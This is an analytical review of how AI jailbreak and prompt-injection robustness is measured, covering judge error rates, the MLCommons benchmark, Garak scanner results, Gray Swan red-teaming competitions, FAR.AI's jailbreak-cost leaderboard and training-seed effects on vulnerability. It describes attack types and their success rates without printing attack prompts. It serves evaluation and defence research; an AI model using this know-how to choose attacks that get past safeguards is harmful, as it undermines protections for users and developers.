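*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A trained classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Three general-purpose language models caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses, depending on the model, though 81% to 94% of the responses they flagged were harmful. If 40% of a set of responses were harmful, the classifier would report a success rate of about 47%, and the language model that missed the most would report about 3%.

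*A Coin Flip for Safety* is more pessimistic. Its researchers obtained human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The responses came from four open-weight models, which were given either plain requests or one of four kinds of attack. People considered only 1,437 of the responses (22%) harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time. On responses to plain requests, one widely used classifier was right 45% of the time for a Llama model and 58% for a Gemma model.

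These figures come from an unusually hard sample. It contained only responses the first judge had flagged, so that judge had wrongly flagged every harmless response in it, and ordinary refusals were mostly absent. Accuracy was near chance on this sample but would probably be much higher over a whole test.

Difficult cases can still decide a ranking, especially between attacks that make different numbers of attempts. One method in the study tries up to 10,000 variations of each request. In one comparison, it initially had the highest success rate of any attack. The researchers then multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful, and this method's rate became the lowest. The correction removes false positives but doesn't account for harmful responses that the judge missed, so the corrected rates may be too low.

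Using several judges together did not solve the problem. For some requests, the judges in the study were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. They may have learned the same habits, such as reacting to alarming vocabulary.

### What happens when a scanner changes its judge

Vulnerability scanners are programs that send large numbers of prepared attacks to an AI system and report the share of attempts that succeeded. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu (2026) examined Garak, a popular open-source scanner, to find out how much its results would change if they replaced only the judge.

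The study ran 25 of Garak's attack categories against three models: Mistral-Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. It used up to 100 prompts per category and repeated each scan three times, producing about 23,000 responses. The temperature was set to zero to limit random variation. Both Garak's own judges and Grok 4.1, a language model from xAI, assessed every response. Of Garak's judges, 82% use fixed rules such as keyword matching, while Grok was given general instructions for recognising a successful attack.

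The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and in six of those they differed on more than half. In the Misleading category, they differed on 97%.

To find out which judges were right, the researchers asked a third model, GPT-5.2, to assess the responses in the 22 disputed categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time, and Grok 4.1 did 89% of the time. The study reports these figures as accuracy, but they measure agreement with another language model, which could share some of Grok's mistakes. To check GPT-5.2's verdicts, the first author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with it on 93% of them. In ten of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 had counted a success where he saw a failure. This check supports the general finding, but one person's labels are weak evidence for small differences between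 judges.

The simple rules did better than Grok 4.1 in four categories. One of these, Leak Replay, tests whether a model can reproduce text from its training data, and fixed rules are good at checking for exact text. Garak's results were most accurate, at 89.9%, when the researchers replaced the judges in 17 categories and kept the original rules in the rest. A majority vote of three language models was slightly less accurate than Grok 4.1 alone.

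These results mean that when a company scans its system regularly, a new version of the scanner can make the scores suddenly improve or decline even if the system has not changed. Saving the old responses and running the new judge on them would show how much of the change came from the scanner.

Erez and colleagues also report that uncertainty about the success rate depends mainly on the attack and hardly at all on the model, which would help anyone comparing models on the same attacks. But they calculate the uncertainty from an agreement rate for each attack. If that rate pools all three models, the method itself would make the uncertainty the same for each model.

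### The MLCommons judge

MLCommons is unusually open about its judge's mistakes. The judge is a group of language models that first checks for a refusal, decodes any disguised text, and then scores the response for legitimization and enablement. Maple and colleagues report that it passed 16.4% of harmful responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as violations, with both error rates above their target. They had chosen to accept more false alarms so that the judge would miss fewer harmful responses.

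They measured these errors against 859 responses with human labels. Nine people independently labelled the first 40. Their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. People can disagree about the scores and still agree on the verdict because the difference between 0 and 1 on either scale doesn't affect the verdict, and a 2 on one scale is enough for a violation, whatever the other score is.

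The remaining 819 responses each had only one labeller, so the agreement of 0.88 comes from less than 5% of the set. MLCommons also used these labels to choose its judge. If it calculated that judge's error rates from the same labels, the rates are probably a little too low.

The reported error rates cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. If the judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of harmful ones, it would flag at least 37.9% of responses from any system, including a perfectly safe one. In fact, it flagged only 18.65% of responses to attacks and 11.08% of responses to plain requests. Putting the attack figure into the correction formula gives

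α = (0.1865 − 0.379) ÷ (0.836 − 0.379) = −0.42

A harmful response rate of -42% is impossible. If the judge flags harmful responses at least as often as safe ones, its false positive rate in the attack test was at most 18.65%, less than half its rate in the labelled set.

The likely explanation is that the two sets contained different mixtures of responses. For example, a judge that never flags a plain refusal but flags half of all other safe responses would have a false positive rate of 37.5% if refusals made up a quarter of the safe responses, but only 10% if they made up four-fifths. The labelled responses came from 15 requests, ten attacks and 12 systems, while the benchmark used 264 requests, 11 attacks and eight systems. To correct the benchmark's results, MLCommons would need labels for a sample of the responses scored in the benchmark.

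MLCommons also used the judge to help select the benchmark's requests. It gave candidate requests to 12 systems and kept those that drew at least two responses the judge labelled unsafe. With a false positive rate of 10% and independent errors, about a third of requests that all 12 systems handled safely would pass this filter by accident. MLCommons then ranked the remaining requests by how many systems had responded safely, which favours the ones most likely to have passed by accident. Two people reviewed the top candidates for a clear harmful purpose, so the final requests are probably harmful enough, but there is less reason to believe that each one drew a truly unsafe response.

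### Does relative grading cancel the errors?

Maple and colleagues accept that the unsafe-response rates are imprecise, but consider the judge stable enough for relative grades. MLCommons divides each system's rate of flagged responses by the rate of a fixed reference system. For example, a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns a "Good", and a ratio of 3 or more earns a "Poor". Maple and colleagues say this procedure is meant to absorb part of the error that all systems share.

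Dividing one system's rate of harmful responses by another's cancels one kind of judging error. If a judge misses 16% of harmful responses from every system and makes no false alarms, all the measured rates shrink by the same proportion and their ratios don't change. But false alarms add to each rate, and dividing does not remove them.

Suppose that 2% of the reference system's responses are harmful and 8% of another system's are. Harmful responses are four times as common in the second system, so its grade should be "Poor". A judge that catches 84% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would report rates of about 11.5% for the reference and 15.9% for the other system. The ratio would then be only 1.4, and the grade would be "Good", even though the judge's error rates were the same for both systems.

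Errors that differ between systems are even harder to deal with. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that their judging errors may vary with the attack, the hazard, the system and the test conditions. For example, a system that often answers in an unusual format could trigger more false alarms than the reference system. Dividing by the reference rate would leave that disadvantage in the grade.

The same difficulty affects comparisons of one system under different conditions. The share of flagged responses rose by 7.57 percentage points when MLCommons turned plain requests into attacks. Maple and colleagues say that responses to attacks are much harder to judge, so the false positive rate may have risen as well. If most responses were safe in both conditions, an increase in that rate from 5% to 13% would produce a rise of about this size even if no system became less safe. MLCommons has not published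 separate error rates for the two conditions. It plans to use a larger set of human labels and a new judge in the next version.

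## Giving models the same attacks or attackers the same effort

A judge can only assess the responses that an attack produces, so a comparison also depends on how testers attack each model. Testers can treat models equally in two ways. They can prepare a list of attacks in advance, called a fixed attack set, and use it unchanged on every model. Or they can give attackers the same time, money or number of attempts on each model and let them revise their attacks based on its responses. These revised attacks are called adaptive.

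A fixed set of attacks measures how often a model fails against people who reuse known attacks, while adaptive testing measures how well it resists people who study it and look for its particular weaknesses. A model trained to recognise last year's jailbreaks could do very well on a fixed set and badly against adaptive attackers, and both results would be accurate.

### The same attacks for every system

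The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, from October 2026, uses a fixed set of attacks. To choose the target systems, Maple and colleagues ranked the open-weight chat models available from one hosting service by downloads over the previous month, and allowed each developer at most one model in each of two size classes. Ten models qualified, but two dropped out when the hosting service changed what it offered, leaving three smaller models and five larger ones. MLCommons excluded closed models partly because it wanted to control who kept copies of its prompts.

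Each system received 264 plain requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories such as violent crimes, hate and privacy. It also received versions of those requests that MLCommons had turned into attacks. Every prompt started a new conversation and got one response. MLCommons used 12 attacks, drawn from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, but left one out of the results because of a problem with the judge.

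No attack changed in response to the system it targeted, but the attacks were not neutral. Before the test, the researchers tried various settings for each attack on three models and kept the most successful. One of the three, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the eight systems in the benchmark and had helped write the prompts for one attack. Maple and colleagues calculate that dropping that attack would not change Qwen's grade, but Qwen also influenced the settings of the other attacks. They acknowledge that Qwen's result may look worse than it should.

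Pairing plain and attacked versions of each request lets MLCommons calculate a resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe-response rate on plain requests − safe-response rate under attack

Across all systems, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The judge's high error rates make all these figures approximate. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies that the average for the five larger ones was close to zero.

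The average also hides large differences between hazards. For violent crimes, unsafe responses rose from 1.56% on plain requests to 16.67% under attack, while for sexual content they fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Maple and colleagues explain that systems refuse plain requests about violent crime so reliably that an attack has many refusals to overcome. They add that a hazard with a high starting rate has less room to get worse, but this can't explain much, because a rate of 20% can still rise by 80 percentage points.

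The starting rates are also based on few responses. Each category had 192 responses to plain requests (24 requests to each of eight systems), so a rate of 1.56% means the judge flagged three of them.

A system can have a small resilience gap and still be unsafe. Suppose one system gives unsafe responses to 2% of plain requests and 12% of attacks, and another gives unsafe responses to 20% of plain requests and 18% of attacks. The second has the smaller gap, at −2 points against 10, but it is less safe in both conditions. MLCommons therefore bases its grades on the unsafe-response rate and reports the gap separately.

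The grades depend on which other systems are in the test, because the reference system is the smaller model with the second-best result on plain requests. With only three smaller models, the reference is the middle one. Replacing one of them could change the reference, and with it the grades of systems whose behaviour had stayed the same. The top grade, "Excellent", doesn't depend on the reference, because it requires an unsafe-response rate of at most 0.1%. A single flagged response in 264 plain requests exceeds that limit, so a false alarm from the judge could deny the grade to a perfectly safe system.

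### Why three systems did better under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 all responded unsafely to a smaller share of attacks than of plain requests. This does not show that they are immune to jailbreaks, because Maple and colleagues offer other explanations that their data cannot rule out.

A system may respond harmlessly to an attack only because it doesn't understand it, as when it can't decode an encoded request. A more capable successor might decode the request and comply. Attacks that used encoding had some of the lowest success rates in the benchmark, which fits this explanation. But the three systems are among the larger ones, and failures of understanding should be more common in small models.

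The judge may also miss harmful content when an attack makes a system answer in a disguised form, even if it would have caught the same content in ordinary prose. The measured rate under attack would then be too low.

Alternatively, the systems may have recognised the form of the attack and refused because of that, whatever the request was. A system might reasonably answer a borderline request when it is asked plainly, but the same request looks much more suspicious inside an obvious jailbreak. This could explain why sexual content, where acceptable and unacceptable requests can look alike, was the one hazard with a negative gap. Refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak protects against the jailbreaks a system recognises, but an attacker can look for a form that it doesn't recognise.

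Chance may also explain some or all of a gap slightly below zero. With 264 plain requests, a rate of 11% for one system has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

Testers could help separate these explanations by putting harmless requests into the same jailbreaks. If a system refuses those too, it is reacting to the jailbreak rather than to the request inside it. If it answers them correctly, it can understand requests in that form, and its refusals of harmful ones are more impressive. MLCommons says it may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future.

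### What happens when a fixed set becomes known

The main advantage of a fixed set is that another team can rerun it and check the result. But Maple and colleagues argue that when the prompts are public, developers can train against them and improve their scores without making their models more robust. They also argue that developers can tune responses to satisfy a public judge, but they do not measure how much either happens.

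MLCommons keeps its attack prompts private for this reason, but it took the plain requests from a public practice set of about 12,000 prompts. If a developer had trained a model to refuse those prompts, the model would give fewer unsafe responses to the plain requests. Unless the training also helped against the attacked versions, the resilience gap would grow, so the improvement would make the model look less resilient. Training on well-known jailbreaks would shrink the gap. MLCommons intends to draw future requests from a set it has never released.

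A fixed set of attacks can become outdated even if nobody leaks it. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns published jailbreak papers into working attacks, and reports results from a large collection of attacks on ten models. The strongest attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on as many as eight of the models, but other weaknesses were narrow and appeared only when researchers tested many recent attacks side by side. A short list of older attacks could miss a weakness confined to one model and make that model look safer than it is.

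### Letting people attack in their own way

Public competitions take the other approach. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. The attempts covered 44 scenarios, such as persuading an AI medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. In some scenarios participants wrote to the AI agent directly, and in others they used prompt injection. They saw the results immediately and could revise their attacks. An automated judge first decided whether each attack had succeeded, and participants could appeal to experts at the institute.

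About 62,000 attempts succeeded. Every model failed in every scenario at least once, so the share of goals achieved was 100% for all 22 and could not rank them. The published ranking uses the share of attempts instead. Gray Swan (2025) gives the numbers behind it, which show how unevenly people spread their efforts:

| Model | Attempts | Successes | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% |
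| OpenAI o3 | 13,958 | 349 | 2.50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57,382 | 3,380 | 5.89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% |

Some of the imbalance arose because Gray Swan added o3 near the end. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated o3's rate. By then, participants had spent weeks developing attacks on other models and could try their best ones on o3 straight away, so an attempt in the last week probably had a better chance of succeeding than one in the first.

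The prizes also affected what people attacked. Gray Swan awarded $171,800 for the number of distinct successes, for speed, and for being first to break a given model in a given scenario, among other things. Breaking the same model again in the same scenario added nothing to a person's place in the main ranking, so it made more sense to move on to a combination that was still unbroken. This may be why the strongest model in the table received almost twice as many attempts as Llama 3.1 405B.

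When testers move on from a scenario after their first success, the hardest scenarios take up most of the attempts. This lowers the share of attempts that succeed, as in the earlier example of a tester with ten goals.

A similar effect may explain why Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7% across types of rule-breaking, although the highest rate for any model in the ranking is 6.49%. Both figures can be right if the 12.7% weights each scenario equally and the ranking weights each attempt equally.

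The top five competitors tied on exactly 924 distinct successes and were ranked by speed. Since 924 is 21 times 44, they had probably broken nearly every combination of model and scenario. Attackers this skilled could break all the models in a month. The ranking of models therefore reflects how much work it took to break each one, and it mixes the work of these experts with that of beginners.

### A second competition with hidden names

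Fame could distort a competition too, if everybody wanted to break the best-known model. Gray Swan hid the models' names in the first challenge. In the next one, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, each participant saw a different set of made-up names in alphabetical order, so the model at the top of the list was effectively random. This competition covered only prompt injection, and an attack usually had to succeed without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final response. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

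The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted and Opus in 13 of them. Effort was still unequal, but this time attackers made more attempts on Gemini, the weakest model, with about 19,600 compared with 12,000 on Opus.

Dziemian and colleagues believe the ranking mostly reflects real differences between models. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often on models with more attackers. Successes also rose roughly in line with attempts, so stopping earlier would not have changed the ranking much. These are good reasons to trust large differences, such as the one between Opus and Gemini, but weaker reasons to trust small ones, because groups of similar size can differ in skill.

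A few participants strongly influenced the results. One participant contributed all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-identical attacks. With small changes, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not entered, several models might have looked safer. Using a fixed set of attacks avoids this dependence on who enters, though the results still depend on who wrote the attacks.

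Gray Swan could equalise effort more strictly by assigning people to models. The same group could spend a set number of hours on each model, in random order so that the attackers' growing experience didn't always count against the same model. That would cost more per attempt than a public competition and attract fewer people with unusual ideas. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes competitions as valuable mainly for what they reveal about dedicated attackers, particularly when models already resist known attacks.

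Gray Swan has since run five more rounds of the competition between early 2026 and August, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection. Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios and the latest models for each round. This keeps the test current, but a lower success rate in a later round could come from harder scenarios.

### Turning a competition into a fixed set

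Successful attacks from a competition can be reused as a fixed test for later models. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 attacks from the first challenge to create the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Anthropic later used to test Claude Opus 4.5. They planned to keep its leaderboard private to stop developers from training for it. But Gray Swan gave the full attack data from the challenge to the AI developers that had co-sponsored it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for testing future models. A sponsor could therefore have seen attacks that a rival had not. This is a reason to ask whether a sponsor trained on the attacks before comparing its model with a non-sponsor's, though it isn't evidence that any sponsor did.

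Dziemian and colleagues made a similar set of 2,679 successful attacks from the second competition and ran it on all 13 models, plus two that had not taken part. Comparing the results with the competition's shows how well a fixed set reproduces the results of live attackers. Opus 4.5 was still the most robust, with attacks succeeding 2.5% of the time, and the other Claude models also did well. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model by a wide margin in the competition, but on the fixed set attacks succeeded against it 45% of the time, less often than against Nova 1 Premier (51%) or Qwen3 VL (53%).

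All the rates were higher than in the competition because every attack in the set had already broken at least one model. More importantly, the results depended on which model each attack had originally broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Attackers had found few ways to break Opus, so only 44 of the 2,679 attacks came from it, and most came from weaker models.

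Such a set is an easy test for a strong model. At least half of Opus's own 44 attacks worked on it again, so they made up at least a third of the roughly 67 that succeeded. Without them, its rate would have been below 2%. The same reasoning applies to models that were not in the competition. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 16%, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro may well be more robust, but the set included many attacks chosen because they worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none designed for Gemini 3 Pro.

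### FAR.AI's expert attacks

FAR.AI's leaderboard, which ranks models by the cost of jailbreaking them, falls between a fixed set of attacks and a competition. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million valid ways. They tested 1,000 combinations that the software chose at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together by hand.

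The test has three stages, which save money by discarding weak attacks early. FAR.AI first tries each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If the combination works on at least half of the requests in an area, FAR.AI tries it on 24 new ones in that area. If it works on at least half of those, FAR.AI tries it on all 72 requests for the area, and calls it a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of them. The estimated cost is what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend on random combinations before finding a universal jailbreak.

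| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

On the weaker models, expert attacks were far more likely than random ones to be universal jailbreaks. The shares were 77% and 6% for Grok 4.5, and 46% and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A price calculated from random attacks therefore applies to an attacker with good tools but no judgement, and a skilled attacker would probably pay much less.

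But even the expert red-teamer relied on general experience and did not adapt the attacks to any of the four models. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that repeatedly revise an attack based on a model's responses because running them on so many requests would cost too much. They note that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The leaderboard is therefore good at identifying weak safeguards but can't rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

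The zeros are also less certain than they look. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still work, which would be 300,000 out of 100 million.

Errors by the automated judge also make the 75% threshold harder to reach. FAR.AI checked the judge against human labels and found that it missed 23.6% of successful attacks and counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes. At those rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, the judge missed 33% of successes, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average and fail to qualify. The error rates vary between models and attacks, and some biological jailbreaks did qualify on an earlier Grok model, but a count of zero in biology is still weak evidence that no reliable jailbreak exists.

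### How well fixed tests predict adaptive results

The leaderboard partly supports cheap, fixed testing. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Timm and colleagues compared the success rates of random and expert attacks in each of the five areas. The two rankings of the ten model-area combinations had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical order. Random attacks therefore found largely the same weak spots as the expert, but less efficiently. However, both groups of attacks used the same building blocks, so their rankings were likely to agree. The correlation also covers only two models, both weak.

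Tests with truly adaptive attacks are less encouraging. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares several defences against prompt injection on two small open-weight models. On Qwen3-4B, the success rate of the best fixed attack on each defence averaged 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the best adaptive attack. The difference on a Llama model was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences with the lowest attack success rates under fixed attacks had among the largest increases under adaptive ones, with rates of up to 50%. A defence chosen by its fixed-attack score may therefore handle only familiar attacks. The researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases already known to be vulnerable, so the rates would probably be lower in a broader test.

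*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) finds a similar pattern in much stronger models. Fixed templates almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. The most successful method was an automated search that tries several versions of an attack, keeps the promising ones and develops them further. It succeeded in 5.0% to 8.8% of attempts, depending on the model. A buyer who saw only the results for fixed templates might think the models were almost impossible to jailbreak. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for either model, which is compatible with these results because an attacker can succeed occasionally without having a method that works on three-quarters of requests.

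If adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate by the same amount for every model, fixed tests would still rank the models correctly. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) suggests that the change can vary widely between models. Cisco compared attacks made in a single message with attacks spread over a conversation, in which the attacker can build on earlier responses. The success rates differed by 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite. Differences this large, in opposite directions, are enough to reverse a ranking. However, attacks spread over a conversation are not necessarily adaptive, since someone can write all the messages in advance, and Cisco sells AI security products.

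Fixed tests are therefore most trustworthy when they find failures. If a model fails against a list of public attacks, as Grok 4.5 did, an adaptive attacker can use the same attacks and will do at least as well. When two models both pass, the fixed test gives little reason to prefer either, and testers need adaptive attackers to tell them apart. Testers can save money by running the fixed set on every model first, then paying skilled attackers to test only those that pass.

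## Why model families fail in different places

A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under a common name, such as Claude or Gemini. People often call one family more robust than another, which treats vulnerability as a single quantity. If it is, any reasonable selection of attacks should rank the families in the same order, but if families have different strengths and weaknesses, the ranking will depend on which attacks and harms the tester includes.

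### One scale or many

The Rasch model, a formula from educational testing, gives an exact version of the single-quantity view. Each system i has a vulnerability v and each attack prompt j has a difficulty d:

Pr[prompt j succeeds on system i] = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d_j − v_i))

Under this formula, if System A has a higher vulnerability v than System B, every prompt is more likely to succeed on A. The formula therefore can't represent two systems that are each more vulnerable to different prompts. CAISI uses this formula to place models on a single scale of capability, but it reports safeguard results for cyberattacks and biology separately.

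The formula works surprisingly well for jailbreaks. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, fitted it to 50 models and used it to predict the overall attack success rates of 29 others. With only five prompts per new model, the predictions were off by 12.5 percentage points on average. Adding information about which models gave similar responses reduced the error to 10.8 points. Responses to prompts about adult content helped predict success rates for every other kind of harm, and even responses to harmless prompts were useful. This suggests models have a general tendency to refuse or comply.

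But the models ranged from tiny open-weight ones to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and very different models are easier to rank than similar ones. The judge behind these figures also counted almost any response without a refusal phrase as a success. And predicting a model's average doesn't show that it fails on the same prompts as other models with that average.

A model's developer was an imperfect guide to its behaviour. Helm and colleagues tested defences designed for one model on other models. A defence worked slightly better when it had been designed for the model with the most similar responses than when it had been designed for a model by the same developer.

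Tests that vary one feature of an attack at a time show clearer profiles. In *MMJailBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that accept images, rewording the prompt changed the success rate by more than 80 percentage points on some models, while others were more sensitive to the medium that carried the instruction. Profiles can differ even between models from the same company. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* compared four types of attack on three Anthropic models, and the most successful type was not the same for all three.

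How well a model resists attacks also depends on the type of harm requested. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports stronger resistance to requests that directly threaten human life than to other harmful requests. In *LJ-Bench* (2026), which covers older models, the Gemini family's most harmful responses under nearly every attack were to requests about crimes against property. Under the strongest attacks, though, almost all the Gemini and GPT models scored at least 4.5 out of 5 for harm in every category, so a very strong attack can hide which categories a model is weakest in.

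### Training the same model again

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model family's weak points depend on chance rather than on its developer's choices, such as which text to train on.

The researchers started with DataDecide, a public collection of models that had been through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They used 25 data recipes, each a particular selection of training text. For each recipe, the collection has three models, each with a billion parameters and its own pretraining run. The three runs used the same text and differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting values and the order of the text. The researchers then gave each of the 75 models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced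 150 models.

Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. An automated judge decided which responses were refusals. A model's vulnerability on a prompt was the share of its coherent responses that were not refusals, and its vulnerabilities on all 3,212 prompts made up its profile.

To compare two profiles, the researchers calculated their correlation, r, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. With only 20 responses per prompt, random variation would keep r below 1 even for identical models, so they corrected for it:

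corrected correlation = r ÷ √(ρ_a × ρ_b)

Here ρ is each model's reliability, estimated from how well half of its responses predict the other half.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over | Leads of 10–20 points that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run, data and safety examples | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data and safety examples | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
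| Safety examples only | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

In the table, a "reliable" jailbreak is a prompt that avoids refusal at least nine times in ten. Attack templates are standard wrappers for harmful requests. The last column shows how often a template that beats another by 10 to 20 points on one model loses to it on the second.

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. The best of 91 templates on one model was also the best on its partner in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. A red team that tests one model and reports "the strongest attack" may therefore be describing a chance result of that model's training.

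Models agree partly because certain templates work on nearly everything and certain requests are easy to get answered. When Chang and colleagues removed these effects, leaving only how a model reacts to a particular request inside a particular template, the correlation was still 0.946 for models from the same run but only 0.421 for models from different runs on the same data.

The researchers also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. Processors do not perform the training calculations identically each time, and the tiny differences grow during training. Models from runs with the same seed had a correlation of 0.844, only slightly higher than for different seeds. A developer that repeated its own recipe as exactly as possible would probably still get a model with somewhat different weak points.

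### What happened with different safety data

All 150 models had learned to refuse from the same examples. In a follow-up, Chang and colleagues replaced 110,800 of those examples with the same number from other public sources and trained 12 more models. On the main recipe, models from the same run were again more alike than models from different runs. The difference was 0.178, compared with 0.175 under the original safety data.

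But when they compared models from the same pretraining run across the two sets of safety data, the correlation was 0.558, although they had predicted it would exceed 0.811. Switching the safety data therefore changed the profile more than starting a new pretraining run did, so the finding about pretraining runs applies only to models with the same safety training.

Most of the drop came from prompts in a collection called WildJailbreak, where the correlation was 0.390, compared with 0.821 on a set of jailbreaks written by people. The original safety data included WildJailbreak's training prompts, which may explain the difference. A developer can therefore change how its model responds to one style of attack without much changing how it responds to another.

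The experiment has other limits. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the judge checked only for refusals and missed many of them. It put the average vulnerability at 0.528, which fell to 0.278 after a correction based on human labels. The judge's errors are unlikely to explain the main result, because two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four of the models by hand and still found that models from the same run were more alike.

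### How much of a family difference could be chance

Chance affected how often the models failed as well as where. The data recipe accounted for about 49% of the variation in average vulnerability, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%, though all three estimates are rough. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked the recipes in the opposite order from the six-model averages in 23.4% of comparisons.

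One model's average was typically 3.44 percentage points from its recipe's true average. The difference between two models has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 4.9 points, so two equally good recipes could easily produce models five points apart, and occasionally ten. A gap of a few points between two families is therefore weak evidence that one developer has better methods, though nobody knows whether the same figures hold for frontier models. Variation of this size can't explain a gap like the 86 points between DeepSeek and the US models in NIST's 2025 test.

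This kind of chance matters less to a buyer, who gets one particular model. If luck in training made that model harder to jailbreak, the buyer still gets a model that is harder to jailbreak. Chance becomes a problem when someone uses the result to judge a developer's methods or predict how its next model will behave.

Averaging over several pretraining runs would reduce the uncertainty, but it takes a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which each run of a seven-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of processor time. Testing several members of a family takes less compute, but it helps less if they all come from the same pretraining run, because they may share the chance effects of that run.

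### How category weights change a ranking

When systems have different profiles, an overall score depends on how much each harm counts. If w is the weight on a category and the weights add up to 1, the overall rate is

overall ASR = sum of (w × ASR in that category)

Suppose attacks on System A succeed for 5% of cyber requests and 30% of biology requests, while attacks on System B succeed for 20% of cyber requests and 10% of biology requests.

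| Weight on cyber | Weight on biology | System A | System B | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 17.5% | 15% | B |
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 18% | A |

The systems swap ranks when cyber has a weight of about 57%. A tester may choose such weights without noticing. If every request counts equally, a list of 80 cyber requests and 20 biology requests produces the second row. Using equal numbers of requests per category is also a choice of weights. A bank might care mostly about cyberattacks, while a government might give biology more weight because one success could kill many people.

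If one system is safer in every category, no set of weights applied to both systems can reverse their order. Publishing the rate for each category lets readers check this and apply their own weights.

A ranking can also use the weakest category instead of an average. The headline prices on FAR.AI's leaderboard are close to this, because Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it passes their threshold in any one of five areas. A model with excellent biology safeguards and poor cyber safeguards would therefore look cheap to jailbreak. This approach is reasonable when the attacker will accept any kind of harm, but it is less useful to a company worried about just one.

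### Comparing open-weight and closed models

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the results of a September 2026 test in which Scale, an AI data and testing company, gave six models 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts. People wrote the prompts, which were single messages covering eight kinds of attack capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the responses, counting a response as a violation if it was oriented towards attack and specific enough to act on.

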